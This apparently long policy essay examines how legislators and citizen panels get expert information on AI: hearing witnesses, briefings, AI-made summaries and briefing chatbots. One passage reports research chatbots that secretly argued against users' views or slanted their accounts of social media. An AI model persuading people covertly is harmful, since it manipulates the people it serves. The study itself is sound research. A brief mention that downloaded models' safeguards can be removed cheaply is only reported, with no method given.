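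If the members want opposite boxes, each gains only when the prize is in the box they prefer. This halves the value of one neutral witness to 15 points and makes an advocate the better choice. The average fell to 0.40, as expected, but with only three sessions under each set of rules, this fall is less certain than the one from 2.99 to 1.15.

Park set the value of an advocate in the experiment, so the results show how people respond to such a reward but not how often real members face one. Park argues that politicians would respond more strongly than students because they are better at political calculation. But politicians also have reputations to protect, which the students in the laboratory did not. *How Congress Gathers Information* (Ban, Park and You, 2025) describes real members as under pressure both to act as politicians and to write laws that solve actual problems.

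The game is easier than a real hearing in one way, because everyone in it knows which witnesses are neutral. A legislator listening to a computer scientist who used to advise a screening company has to guess whether the witness is neutral.

### After the Office of Technology Assessment closed

A committee chair who wants neutral experts still has to find them. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to study new technologies. Committees, but not individual members, could ask it for reports, and its staff helped committees sort through research and competing experts. After the new House majority closed the office in 1995, one might have expected the committees that had used it most to call more outside researchers to replace it.

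Ban and colleagues found the opposite. They picked out two House committees, Energy and Commerce and Science, Space, and Technology, which had requested 55 reports between 1990 and 1995. The Small Business Committee had requested one. They then used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect of closure = change in the two committees − change in the other committees

Subtracting the other committees' change removes anything that affected the whole House equally, such as the new majority's general taste in witnesses.

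Before 1995, the share of witnesses from think tanks and universities had moved in much the same way in the two committees as in the others. In the Congress of 1995–96, it fell by 4.6 percentage points in the two committees relative to the others. The relative decline was 1.7 points in the next Congress and 3.7 points in the one after. The share had averaged only 7.3% before the closure, so these declines amounted to between about a quarter and almost two thirds of it.

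The evidence comes from only two committees, so anything else that changed in them in 1995, such as the interests of a new chair, would look like an effect of the closure. The House also cut the staff of all its committees then. Subtraction removes the effect of these cuts only if they hurt every committee equally, and they may have done more harm where staff had to find technical witnesses. Ban and colleagues suggest that the cuts help explain why the two committees could not make up for the closure. It is at least plausible that only somebody who already knows the field can recognise a good expert on a new technology, and that these committees had just lost such people.

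### Witnesses on AI

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Her appendix lists 21 witnesses. She classifies eight as purely from the technology industry, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Three more combined industry with academic or ethics research, and two had left the industry. The other eight came from universities, the news media and a state government.

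Leach describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the industry. That description fits the first three hearings better than all six, since seven of the nine witnesses at those three had current ties to the industry. Her text also counts ten of the sixteen participants as industry, which does not match her appendix. No federal officials, labour unions or ordinary citizens testified at the six hearings, although federal officials make up a quarter of witnesses in Congress generally.

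Leach argues that industry witnesses spread three ideas that senators then adopted: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies must lead its development. In her best example, Sam Altman of OpenAI said at the first hearing that his company's tools might one day help to cure cancer, but that current systems could not. At the second hearing, Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, turned this forecast into a statement about the present by naming curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without Altman's caveat.

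However, Blumenthal may have picked up the idea elsewhere. Leach chose her examples by reading the testimony for themes and does not count how often senators repeated a witness's claim, so it is hard to know how typical this one is. She is also openly critical of the industry. For instance, she thinks AI models copy their training material and do not learn, which many researchers would dispute. The senators also heard from critics. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, computer scientists who testified at the second hearing, had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Blumenthal knew that experts wanted a pause and said he did not expect one.

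More recent House hearings had a different mix of witnesses. The House Oversight Committee's *The Federal Government in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists five witnesses, and the committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025) lists three. Of these eight, four came from think tanks, two had founded companies, one led a trade association and one taught at a university. Again, none was a federal official, though eight witnesses are too few to establish a trend. The minority party had just one witness of its own at each hearing.

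The minority's witness can matter. At the *Shaping Tomorrow* hearing, Kinsey Fabrizio of the Consumer Technology Association, which represents over 1,200 companies, asked Congress to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The minority's witness, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told the same members that such a pause would have threatened states' rights and the public interest.

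### Sponsors and a panel's experts

The organiser of a citizen panel may have sponsors, though it has no political party to please. The November 2025 poll on AI agents had six sponsors: Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal. All of them stand to gain if people trust agents. According to Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, the outside vetters, some of whom also served as experts, included the nonprofits Collective Intelligence Project and Center for Democracy and Technology, as well as academics from two Indian institutions.

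The participants favoured agents for repetitive or low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. They were more open to riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completes an action. They wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. They also liked the idea of agents adapting to a user's culture, provided the agents ask about it rather than guess from the user's location or language.

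In their announcements, Stanford and Meta both describe these results without percentages and report no measure of what participants learned. Both add that the discussions pointed to a need for better public understanding of agents. This could refer to the public at large, or it could mean that the participants themselves were still unsure.

Outside vetting is a good defence against a slanted briefing, but it helps less if the sponsors' interests have shaped the question. The two guiding questions Meta lists for the poll are how people should use AI agents and where they see the most value in them. Both presuppose that companies will release agents and that people will use them, so a participant who thinks companies should wait needs a different question.

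Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said that the results underscored "the importance of our key focus areas". This may be because the company had correctly guessed what people want, or because the poll kept to subjects the company was comfortable with. It would be better evidence of independence if the sponsors had published a result that embarrassed them. Having six sponsors probably helps, since the poll does not depend on any one company's product, but they share an interest in the technology. Stanford also announced another forum for 2026 with more companies, which gives the lab a reason to keep sponsors content. Nothing in the announcements shows that this affected the results.

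Business influence is easier to spot at a hearing than on a citizen panel. Committee members could see from the witness list whom Fabrizio represented, and Turner Lee could contradict her. Panelists arrive after someone has already chosen the question, and may never learn what else they might have discussed.

### Five minutes each

A subcommittee's *Shaping Tomorrow* hearing on 17 September 2025 shows what members can learn from experts in the time they have. It lasted 77 minutes, and the House Oversight Committee (2025) recorded six of the subcommittee's ten members as present. Each witness made a five-minute statement before the members took their usual five-minute turns.

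John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, put most of his questions to all three witnesses and asked for short answers. All three agreed that the stakes of AI development are high. When he asked whether solar power or fossil fuels were more effective, two of them said they would have to get back to him. Turner Lee then tried to return to an earlier question, but he stopped her because he was short of time.

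Mistakes also went uncorrected. The chair, Nancy Mace, had asked Samuel Hammond, a think-tank economist, about the "singularity", roughly the point at which AI systems can build their own successors. Hammond called 2026 an aggressive forecast and leaned towards 2029. Minutes later McGuire told Hammond he had said 2026, and moved straight on to the next witness. McGuire also quoted a figure from an AI chatbot, that powering American AI by 2030 would take 500,000 acres of solar panels. He then argued for coal, gas and nuclear power without asking any of the witnesses whether the figure was right.

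A witness can also avoid answering a question if the member doesn't follow up. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked Fabrizio whether she agreed that AI would take 30% of the workforce by 2045. She replied that AI would change the workforce and make it better. He thanked her and moved on to another subject.

Members did better when they followed up. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, asked what Hammond meant by deregulating the labour market, and learned that he was thinking of rules such as occupational licensing. Mace then got the members' consent to a second round of questions and used part of it to ask how China obtains American chips despite export controls. Hammond gave her information she could have used the next day. He described intermediaries in Malaysia, Singapore and Taiwan, and told her about two bills on the subject and which of them, as far as he knew, had a House version.

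In the first round, however, Mace had questioned only the majority's witnesses, and Shontel Brown, the senior Democrat, only the minority's. Neither asked Fabrizio and Turner Lee to respond to each other about state laws, the point they most clearly disagreed on.

Rudra, Magleby and Sikdar (2025), in *C-QUERI*, extracted the questions from 16,130 congressional hearings over about 20 years and trained a language model to predict the questioner's party from the wording. With speakers' names removed, the model was right 59% of the time, while always guessing the party that asked more questions would have been right about 52% of the time. So a question's wording gives only a weak indication of the questioner's party.

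This is only indirect evidence about grandstanding, which means using a hearing to promote one's own views rather than to gather information. Members of both parties can grandstand in the same style. In the House Oversight Committee, where partisan fights are common, the model scored 72% against a baseline of 70%, and Rudra and colleagues suggest that both parties there ask similarly aggressive questions. The model beat the baseline by much more in the Veterans' Affairs committees, scoring 61% against 50%. The parties there share broad goals but may describe the problems differently. To measure grandstanding, a researcher would have to check whether members leave witnesses time to answer and whether they use the answers. This can be slow because official transcripts take between two months and two years to appear.

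### Questions from small groups

Panelists have more time to work out what they don't know, because they write their questions together. At Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018, the 99 members listened to experts' talks, discussed them privately at round tables, and drew up questions for a public session. In a sample of four such sessions, each on a different subject, 63 of the experts' 69 answers dealt directly with the question.

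The experts also influenced what members asked. Across 64 expert talks and 24 question sessions, topics that took up more of a talk tended to take up more of the session that followed. Opening addresses and other business had no such link to later questions. The link was strongest when an expert kept to a single topic. It held for academics and for people describing their own experience, but was weaker for female experts. Organisers might therefore check whether the panel is overlooking what female experts said.

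To some extent this is how an assembly should work, since the question sessions exist to discuss the talks. The experts did not dominate the sessions. Nobody recorded the round tables, so members may have raised other topics there and dropped them. Still, a topic that no expert mentions is probably less likely to come up. If nobody tells a panel that the employer would halve every interview to fit in more applicants, the panelists may never think to ask about it.

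Writing questions in groups has drawbacks as well. A panelist who gets a vague answer may have no chance to follow up the way Subramanyam did. Large panels also produce too many questions. If 500 people met in groups of ten and each group sent in one question, three-minute answers would take two and a half hours. Organisers with less time have to merge questions or leave some out, and whoever does this has some of a committee chair's power over what the experts discuss.

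### Evidence that experts keep to themselves

Sometimes the people who hold the most important evidence don't want to share it. A company that sells hiring software, for example, may have tested how often the software rejects qualified applicants from different groups and never published the results. A congressional committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents, while the organiser of a citizen panel can only ask. Committees rarely need subpoenas to get witnesses, because most people are eager to testify, but they can threaten to issue one.

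A subpoena does not guarantee a useful answer. Ban and colleagues point out that a committee can make federal officials appear, but the officials still control how much they share. The same is presumably true of a company's engineers. Members also have to know or suspect that a test exists before they can demand the results. And the majority usually decides whether to issue the subpoena.

Former employees can help with this. The witnesses at the last of the Senate hearings that Leach studied included former staff of OpenAI and Google. Such witnesses can tell a committee what records to ask for, although they only know about the company up to the day they left.

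Hammond wanted the government to have more regular access to the most advanced AI systems. He told the House Oversight Committee's subcommittee that the government should monitor them in real time so that it wouldn't be "the last one to know" what was coming. Without such access, members depend on what companies publish and what a witness happens to mention in five minutes.

In principle, company sponsors could make a panel better informed than a committee. The six companies behind the 2025 poll are well placed to find out how often AI agents make mistakes with payments or act without permission, and they could give panelists the figures without a legal order. Neither announcement mentions such data. An organiser can still ask every sponsor and expert what relevant evidence they have that is not public, and tell the panelists which sponsors or experts declined to answer.

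## Written briefings and AI-made summaries

Committee members and panelists usually read about screening software before they hear from an expert on it. Members get a memo and a briefing book from their staff, and panelists get a booklet, a video or a few screens of text. Somebody made these by condensing much more material, possibly with help from an AI system.

### What legislators read

The majority's staff write the hearing memo, and the minority's staff may write their own. These staffs are small. House committees had more than 2,000 staff in the early 1990s and about 1,200 in 2015, according to *Vital Statistics on Congress*, a Brookings Institution data series. Most of the drop came with the 1995 cuts. A staffer who handles AI for a committee often covers several other subjects too, and relies heavily on what others have already written.

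Much of that comes from the Congressional Research Service, where about 600 people serve 535 voting members and their staff on every subject. Its analysts publish general reports and write confidential memos for members who ask, but they don't recommend policies. For the hiring bill, they could explain how the software works, what discrimination law already covers and what each side argues, and the member would then have to decide what to do. The Government Accountability Office, with more than 3,000 staff, mostly audits federal programmes. Since 2019 it has also had a science and technology team, which does some of the work of the former Office of Technology Assessment. The team's *Generative AI's Environmental and Human Effects* (2025) sets out policy options without recommending any.

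Agencies help write the bills they would have to enforce. Officials told Christopher Walker, a law professor, for *Federal Agencies in the Legislative Process* (2015) that they comment on the drafting of most bills that directly affect their agency. Officials know better than anyone how a rule would work in practice. But these exchanges are often confidential, so outside experts may never get the chance to spot mistakes in them.

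Fellows are another source of expertise. TechCongress, a nonprofit, places engineers and scientists in congressional offices, usually for about a year. In Britain, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology takes on doctoral students for three months to help write its short briefings, which outside experts review before publication. A fellow who knows more about AI than anyone else in the office has a lot of influence over what the member reads, so it matters who funds the fellowship. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation worried about catastrophic risks from AI, was funding fellows who worked on AI policy in Congress.

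### A report by experts and a report by chairmen

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most advanced AI models. He then asked three academics and policy experts for a report. The California Governor's Office (2025) describes their task as helping the state develop "workable guardrails".

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) came out in draft in March 2025. Its three leaders named 24 reviewers, invited comments and published the final version in June, with a chapter on the criticisms they had received and the changes they had made. The reviewers included Yoshua Bengio, who thinks advanced AI could be catastrophic, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who is sceptical of such forecasts. The report lists all the contributors under a university or the Carnegie Endowment, a think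 tank. One of the leaders, Fei-Fei Li, also runs an AI start-up, World Labs, but the title page gives only her post at Stanford.

Bommasani and colleagues took no position on any bill but recommended principles, including more openness from developers, protection for whistleblowers, third-party evaluation and a system for reporting harmful incidents. In July 2025 Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the vetoed bill, used the report to expand a narrower bill, SB 53, and Newsom signed it that September. The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It does not require the third-party evaluation that the report recommended. Legislators may have found the evidence persuasive, but they also knew that a governor would find it awkward to veto a bill based on a report he had asked for.

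The report would be of little use to someone working on the hiring bill, because Bommasani and colleagues deliberately left out AI's effects on work, along with the environmental effects of data centres.

In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, produced a report after a seven-month investigation into why American companies use Chinese AI models with open weights, which anyone can download and adapt. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the committees obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They also received classified briefings and held closed meetings with agencies, companies and researchers. The report is about 50 pages long and makes 12 recommendations, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).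 One is to bar Chinese models from federal contract work.

The House Select Committee on China's announcement, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), makes the conclusion clear. The chairmen begin their foreword by comparing the models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress had to set up a $5 billion programme to replace. The report draws on the companies' internal evaluation records, which a university team would have had trouble getting. But readers cannot check what people told the chairmen in private, and one annex is classified.

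One of their claims shows why such a document is worth checking line by line. They write that, in critical areas such as cybersecurity, it is no longer safe to assume that Chinese models are six months behind. As an example, they cite an American developer, unnamed in the foreword, who reported that a model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. But a five-month gap is close to six, and the developer presumably competes with Zhipu. The chairmen make a better point when they add that anyone can download the Zhipu model and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. A committee member can learn a lot from the report but should read it as they would an advocate's testimony.

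### Inside a panel's briefing

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation briefs people online and then asks what they think of policy proposals. Participants read alone, with no discussion and no experts to question, so they have only the text to learn from. The program's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* prints the full briefing alongside the answers of 1,202 adults, who took the survey in the summer of 2025. The survey covered six proposals and was meant to take about 20 minutes.

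The text first explains how AI programs differ from older software. It then describes benefits, such as earlier detection of tumours, followed by concerns, such as bias and errors. Next it introduces a proposal to make companies pass a test before anyone can use a new AI program for important decisions, such as hiring. Respondents then rate five pairs of arguments, and the argument in favour always comes first.

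| Argument for testing | Found it convincing | Argument against testing | Found it convincing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI could harm millions, so treat it like new drugs | 83% | Government should wait for clear evidence of a problem | 60% |
| Companies cut corners to beat competitors | 84% | Industry can develop tests faster | 64% |
| A fraud detector wrongly accused thousands of people | 84% | Existing laws already make companies liable | 62% |
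| Health insurers used AI to reject valid claims | 82% | Companies lose customers if they harm them | 59% |
| Many AI programs are biased against some groups | 77% | Officials would build their own bias into the tests | 69% |

At the end, 79% of respondents favoured the proposal. Since 83% found the first argument for testing convincing and 60% found the first argument against it convincing, at least 43% found both convincing. They may have been open-minded, or they may have clicked "somewhat convincing" for anything that sounded reasonable.

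Both sides get the same number of arguments, and the opponents' arguments come last before the vote. Three of the arguments for testing describe a case in which AI did harm, such as an unemployment system that led to people losing wages and homes. But none of the arguments against it describes a testing rule that kept a useful product from people who needed it, though such an example might have helped the opponents' case.

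The background text also compares AI programs with new drugs twice before any argument appears. Supporters can then build on the comparison, while opponents have to use part of their first argument to explain why AI programs are "nothing like new drugs". The fraud and lending examples have sources, but the claim about insurers, that hundreds of thousands of people wrongly lost coverage, does not.

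Respondents learn almost nothing about the size of the trade-off, which is a bigger problem for anyone who wants an informed value judgment. The text omits how much a test would cost, how long it would delay a product and how many harmful programs it would catch. Someone thinking about software used in hiring would finish the survey with a view on government testing but no idea whether loosening a threshold wastes 105 interviews or 400.

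The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* credits "experts from each side of the debate" with checking that the briefing was accurate and balanced and that the arguments were the strongest ones being made. This review is probably a real safeguard, but the experts aren't named, so outsiders can't tell whether the opponents of testing were represented by a trade association's best lawyer or someone less committed. The California group and Stanford's lab both named the people who vetted their material.

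### How quickly a brief goes out of date

An accurate brief can become wrong before anyone uses it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which players have to work out the rules and the goal for themselves. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best AI models scored under 1%.

| Date | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted for OpenAI's models |
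| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2026 | Best models at launch | Under 1% | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the standard score for September, and Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) gives the adapted score. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports the 100% figure, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's figure of 70.3% in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

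A citizens' assembly can last most of a year, so a booklet printed for the first weekend could easily be out of date on what AI systems can do by the time members vote. For example, a statement written in March that AI systems could not solve puzzles people find manageable would have been right then but would have misled a panel by September.

Adding the date does not fully solve this, because the score also depends on the setup, the software that passes the game to the model and controls what the model can remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model's score tripled once it could keep its previous reasoning and compress a long history. Neither column of the table is the "true" score. Someone deciding about hiring software would want results from the setup the employer will use, which may be better or worse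 than the one in a published test.

Some parts of a briefing go out of date more slowly than others. Bommasani and colleagues listed the leading models of March 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and newer models have since overtaken all of them. They put the month next to the list, so readers shouldn't mistake it for a current one. Their advice that legislators should be able to revise the thresholds in a law is still good. The Maryland questionnaire was less carefully dated. It told people in 2025 that AI would add several trillion dollars to the world economy, based on four sources from 2023 whose dates appeared only in a footnote.

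Organisers sometimes have a reason to keep an old briefing unchanged. The Program for Public Consultation found that support for a treaty banning autonomous weapons fell from 81% in 2024 to 74% in 2025. If it had rewritten the briefing in between, it would be harder to tell whether the new text had caused the drop. One solution is to give a random half of respondents the old version and the other half the new one.

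### How a summary loses things

When Canada's government consulted the public about its AI strategy, it received 64,600 responses to 26 questions and used several language models, including Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash, to identify common themes. Geist (2026), a law professor, says this cut the work from many months to weeks. The government also used AI to analyse 32 papers from its expert advisers. It published these papers, so readers could compare them with the summary, but it did not publish the public's responses in the same way.

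Asking for common themes makes sense if a minister wants to know what most people said, but it is a poor way to find a rare, important objection. Suppose software splits the 64,600 responses into batches of 100, has a model list the five most common concerns in each, and then has it summarise the lists. Suppose also that 3% of people point out that software which scores job applicants' voices will reject people who stammer. About three people in a typical batch will mention this. If five other concerns are each much more common, it will rarely make a list and will probably be missing from the final summary, even though 1,938 people raised it and nobody told the model to leave it out.

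Zhu and colleagues, in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), collected opinions from 3,000 people on ten questions and had 4,500 people judge summaries of them. They used these judgments to train a model that could rate many more summaries, and then tested 18 language models. They found that the summaries tended to underrepresent minority positions. They also warn that the order in which a model receives the opinions can affect the result.

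Tessler, Bakker and colleagues reported a more encouraging result in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Their system drafted a statement for a small group, the members criticised it, and the system revised it. The revised statements took in the dissenters' criticisms without losing the majority's support. This may have worked better because members could see the draft and object to what it left out, which the 1,938 people in the example above could not do.

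A summary can also hide disagreement. *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation*, a separate analysis by the Canadian technology news site BetaKit, describes a divided public. A list of themes may show that people care about jobs and privacy without showing that they disagree about what to do.

Committee staff face the same problems with shorter documents. In September 2025 House leaders announced that up to 6,000 staff would get access to Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. The number of licences does not show how staff use it, or whether they go back to the testimony after reading a summary. But AI-made claims can reach a hearing unchecked, as John McGuire's figure for solar panels did.

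A summary can mislead a member even if every sentence in it is true. "Loosening the threshold would waste 105 more interviews" is true, but it omits the 75 qualified people who would get an interview. A memo that puts the vendor's evidence on the first page and the civil rights group's on the fourth will favour the vendor among members who stop reading early. If each side has one study, writing that the vendor "found" something and its critics "allege" something also implies that the vendor's study is more credible.

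### Briefing by chatbot

A chatbot can answer a reader's own questions. To build one for a briefing, developers usually store the approved documents in a searchable form. When someone asks a question, the software finds the passages that seem most relevant and gives them to a language model, which uses them to write an answer. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, reduces the risk that the model will invent something, but the answer still depends on which documents the organiser included, which passages the search found and how the model condensed them.

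In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher tested a chatbot that drew on the official voter guide for California's November 2024 referendums. Before the vote, they randomly assigned 1,463 voters to use either the chatbot or the guide itself. The guide is 144 pages long, with four or five pages on each proposition, including an impartial analysis and arguments from both sides. Participants had their source open while they took a quiz on one proposition.

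The chatbot made no difference on basic questions, which people could answer from the first page or two. On questions about later pages, people who read the guide were right 75.7% of the time, and the chatbot raised this by 13.7 percentage points. It also roughly halved the chance that people would be highly certain of a wrong answer. This may be the more valuable effect, because people who know they are unsure might ask an expert.

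A week later, Ash and colleagues quizzed people without letting them use either source, and the two groups did equally well. So the chatbot helped people find facts, but there is no evidence that it helped them remember more. This matters less for a panelist who can keep the tool open while voting than for a legislator who has to respond to a witness on the spot. The chatbot also had no clear effect on how people voted, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule one out.

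Participants had each written questions that mattered to their vote. In a slightly worrying side result, those with the chatbot spent 80% longer looking into their questions but were no more likely to report finding an answer. They may have enjoyed exploring the subject, or the guide may not have contained the answer, in which case a better search tool can't help.

The chatbot in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* by Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) had a narrower purpose. It gave people evidence against false rumours about the 2024 US election, such as claims of large-scale voting by non-citizens, before they read articles spreading them. Of the 5,432 registered voters in the experiment, some talked to the chatbot, some read an AI-written article with the same information, and a control group got AI-written material on other subjects.

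The AI-made corrections lowered belief in the rumours by 0.32 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and by 0.20 points when the researchers contacted people again after the election. The corrections also reduced belief in rumours they did not cover. These changes are small compared with the average starting belief of about 4.7, but the researchers were working in the last days of a presidential campaign.

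The article reduced belief in the rumours about as well as the chatbot did. Only 624 people were assigned to the article formats, so Linegar and colleagues could have missed a small difference. Even so, this result is a good reason for organisers to start with a page of text. Opponents can check a page before the panelists read it. A chatbot gives every panelist a slightly different briefing, and nobody can review all the answers in advance.

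### When the brief is trying to persuade

Many people want AI-written text labelled so that readers can be on their guard. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it.

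Support for the policies rose by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Nearly 95% of people who saw the AI label believed it, but the label had no significant effect on how much their views changed or how accurate they thought the message was. The label referred to an "expert" model, so a blunter warning might have more effect. Gallegos and colleagues also chose subjects on which few people have firm views, and corrected the factual errors in the messages. A panel's organiser should still label AI-written material, because people are entitled to know, but should not rely on the label to protect panel members from a slanted text.

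The harm a slanted chatbot could do depends on whether people talk to it about the subject. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot platform and paid 3,160 people to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against each user's view of a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used a normal chatbot for eight weeks and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

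Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On the researchers' fuller, three-question scale, the covert effect was detectable but only about a tenth as large as the open one. The main reason seems to be lack of opportunity. Even after the researchers added economic news and conversation starters to the platform, 40% of the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned a basic income.

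This is reassuring about everyday chatbots, but much less so about briefing tools. A panelist who opens a chatbot to learn about hiring software will discuss hiring software with it, probably several times, and has reason to think the organiser has checked it. In another experiment, closer to her situation, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that gave either a balanced account or a favourable one. Those who got the favourable account ended up more positive by 0.17 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's views vary. The effect was about half that of the open argument over a basic income, and about 60% of it remained three weeks later. The chatbot achieved this by playing down the disadvantages, without lying to people or pressuring them.

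### Checking a brief before anyone reads it

The most reliable way to check a brief is also the most tedious. Every factual sentence should link to the page it came from, and someone other than the writer should open the links. A checker who opened the link for the 105 wasted interviews would find that the figure in the study could be anything from 60 to 250, and that the brief had left out this range. AI systems can do a first pass, but a person should check any claim that could change someone's vote.

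Links catch mistakes and inventions but don't reveal what is missing. For that, an organiser can commission a second summary from someone who has not seen the first, and then compare the two. Two language models given the same instruction may leave out the same things, so a person should write at least one of the summaries, or at least read a random sample of the originals. The sample need not be large. If 3% of responses mention applicants who stammer, the chance that 100 randomly chosen responses all fail to mention them is

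0.97¹⁰⁰ = 0.048

or about 5%. An afternoon's reading would probably turn up the objection that the batches lost.

The draft should then go to people who disagree with each other. For the hiring bill, the organiser or committee staff could send it to a screening company and a civil rights group and ask each for the most important fact it omits and the sentence they most object to. Opponents have a motive to find slanted wording that a neutral reviewer would miss. They may also demand changes that make the brief worse, so somebody has to make the final decision. It helps to print the reviewers' names and any objections that remain. If the panel will use a chatbot, both sides should get to question it beforehand, and the organiser should keep a record of its answers to panelists.

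Every claim about what AI can or cannot do needs a date, the name of the system, the test setup and the name of whoever ran it. "AI cannot solve unfamiliar puzzles" should become "In March 2026 the best models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3, according to the ARC Prize Foundation", so that a reader in November knows to look for a newer result. Someone should still check again in the week before the meeting and tell members who have already read the brief what has changed.

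## Checking what members and panelists learned

A panelist can read the whole briefing on hiring software, attend every expert session and still wrongly believe that loosening the threshold wastes 400 interviews. The organiser's records will show that she had the chance to learn the right figure, but nobody will know whether she learned it unless someone asks her.

### Telling learning from exposure

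The usual method is to ask panelists the same factual questions before and after the event. Suppose 20% of them know at the start roughly how many interviews the looser threshold would waste, and 55% know at the end. Some of that gain may have other causes. The first survey can make people curious enough to look up the answer, and hiring software may be in the news that month. If the share rises from 20% to 30% in a control group that only takes the surveys, the effect of the event is

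(55 − 20) − (30 − 20) = 25 percentage points

Guessing can raise scores too. Suppose a question has four possible answers plus "don't know", and a weekend of discussion makes 20% of the panel confident enough to guess at random instead of choosing "don't know". A quarter will guess correctly, so the score rises by 5 percentage points although nobody has learned anything. The share of wrong answers rises by 15 points, which is a good reason to publish it as well.

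It is harder to tell whether learning changed people's opinions. One can compare panelists who learned a lot with those who learned little, but the two groups may differ in other ways, such as how much they trust experts. The hiring example allows a more precise check. Before the event, the organiser asks each panelist how many wasted interviews she would accept to find one more qualified person, her *w*. For people who believed the figure of 400, learning the correct figure lowers the break-even point from 5.3 to 1.4. Among them, it should change the votes of only those whose *w* lies between those two numbers. A panelist whose *w* is 1, for example, should vote for the strict threshold either way. If panelists with a *w* of 1 switch to the loose threshold as often as those with a *w* of 3, something other than the figure has changed their votes, perhaps how much they liked an expert.

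For the same reason, a panelist whose *w* is 8 can learn the right figure and sensibly vote the same way, so panelists may have learned something even if their opinions don't change.

### Briefing state legislators

Researchers rarely quiz legislators. Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, found them "more willing to accept information than to confess what they do not know", so he gave them information and observed what they did with bills.

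Zelizer spent two years working for the Veterans Caucus of a state legislature he does not name. A caucus is an informal group of legislators with a shared interest, and it has no formal power over bills. In his first experiment, he took 16 bills about veterans and randomly picked four to brief each of 76 lower-chamber members on. He briefed 74 of them in person. A one-page report on each bill set out the current law, the problem, the proposed solution and the cost. The other 12 bills served as each member's comparison.

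Members signed on to 13.5% of the bills Zelizer had briefed them on and 8.1% of the others, a difference of 5.4 percentage points. The effect was about the same for bills that reached the floor as for bills that died in committee. Zelizer takes this as evidence that his briefings did more than alert members to a bill's existence, since members would hear about any bill that came to a vote.

These results show that members responded to the briefings, but not that they learned from them. Most of the briefings presented the bill favorably, and each report prominently named the bill's sponsors. A member could have signed because the page was persuasive, or because a sympathetic staffer had made the effort to visit, and still been unable to state the bill's cost a week later.

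One bill gives a better idea of what members took in. It contained a drafting error that led powerful lobbyists to oppose it, and the briefing on it was critical. Among members Zelizer had not briefed on the bill, 93% voted for it. Support was about 17 points lower among those he had briefed. He finds this reassuring because members seem to have cared whether the bill was well made. However, the sponsor had corrected the error before the floor debate, and briefed members were still less likely to vote for the bill. They may have distrusted the correction or relied on an outdated briefing. Zelizer also acknowledges that this is only one bill, which he picked out afterwards.

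### Learning from a colleague

Most members of this legislature shared an office suite with at least one colleague, always from the same party. Zelizer repeated the experiment the next year with 81 members and 16 new bills, then looked at whether briefing one member affected the others in the suite.

| Who received a briefing on the bill | Bills cosponsored | Adjusted effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
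| Nobody in the suite | 10.4% | |
| Only an officemate | 19.1% | +3.5 points |
| Only the member | 20.8% | +4.5 points |
| Both | 19.7% | +11.8 points |

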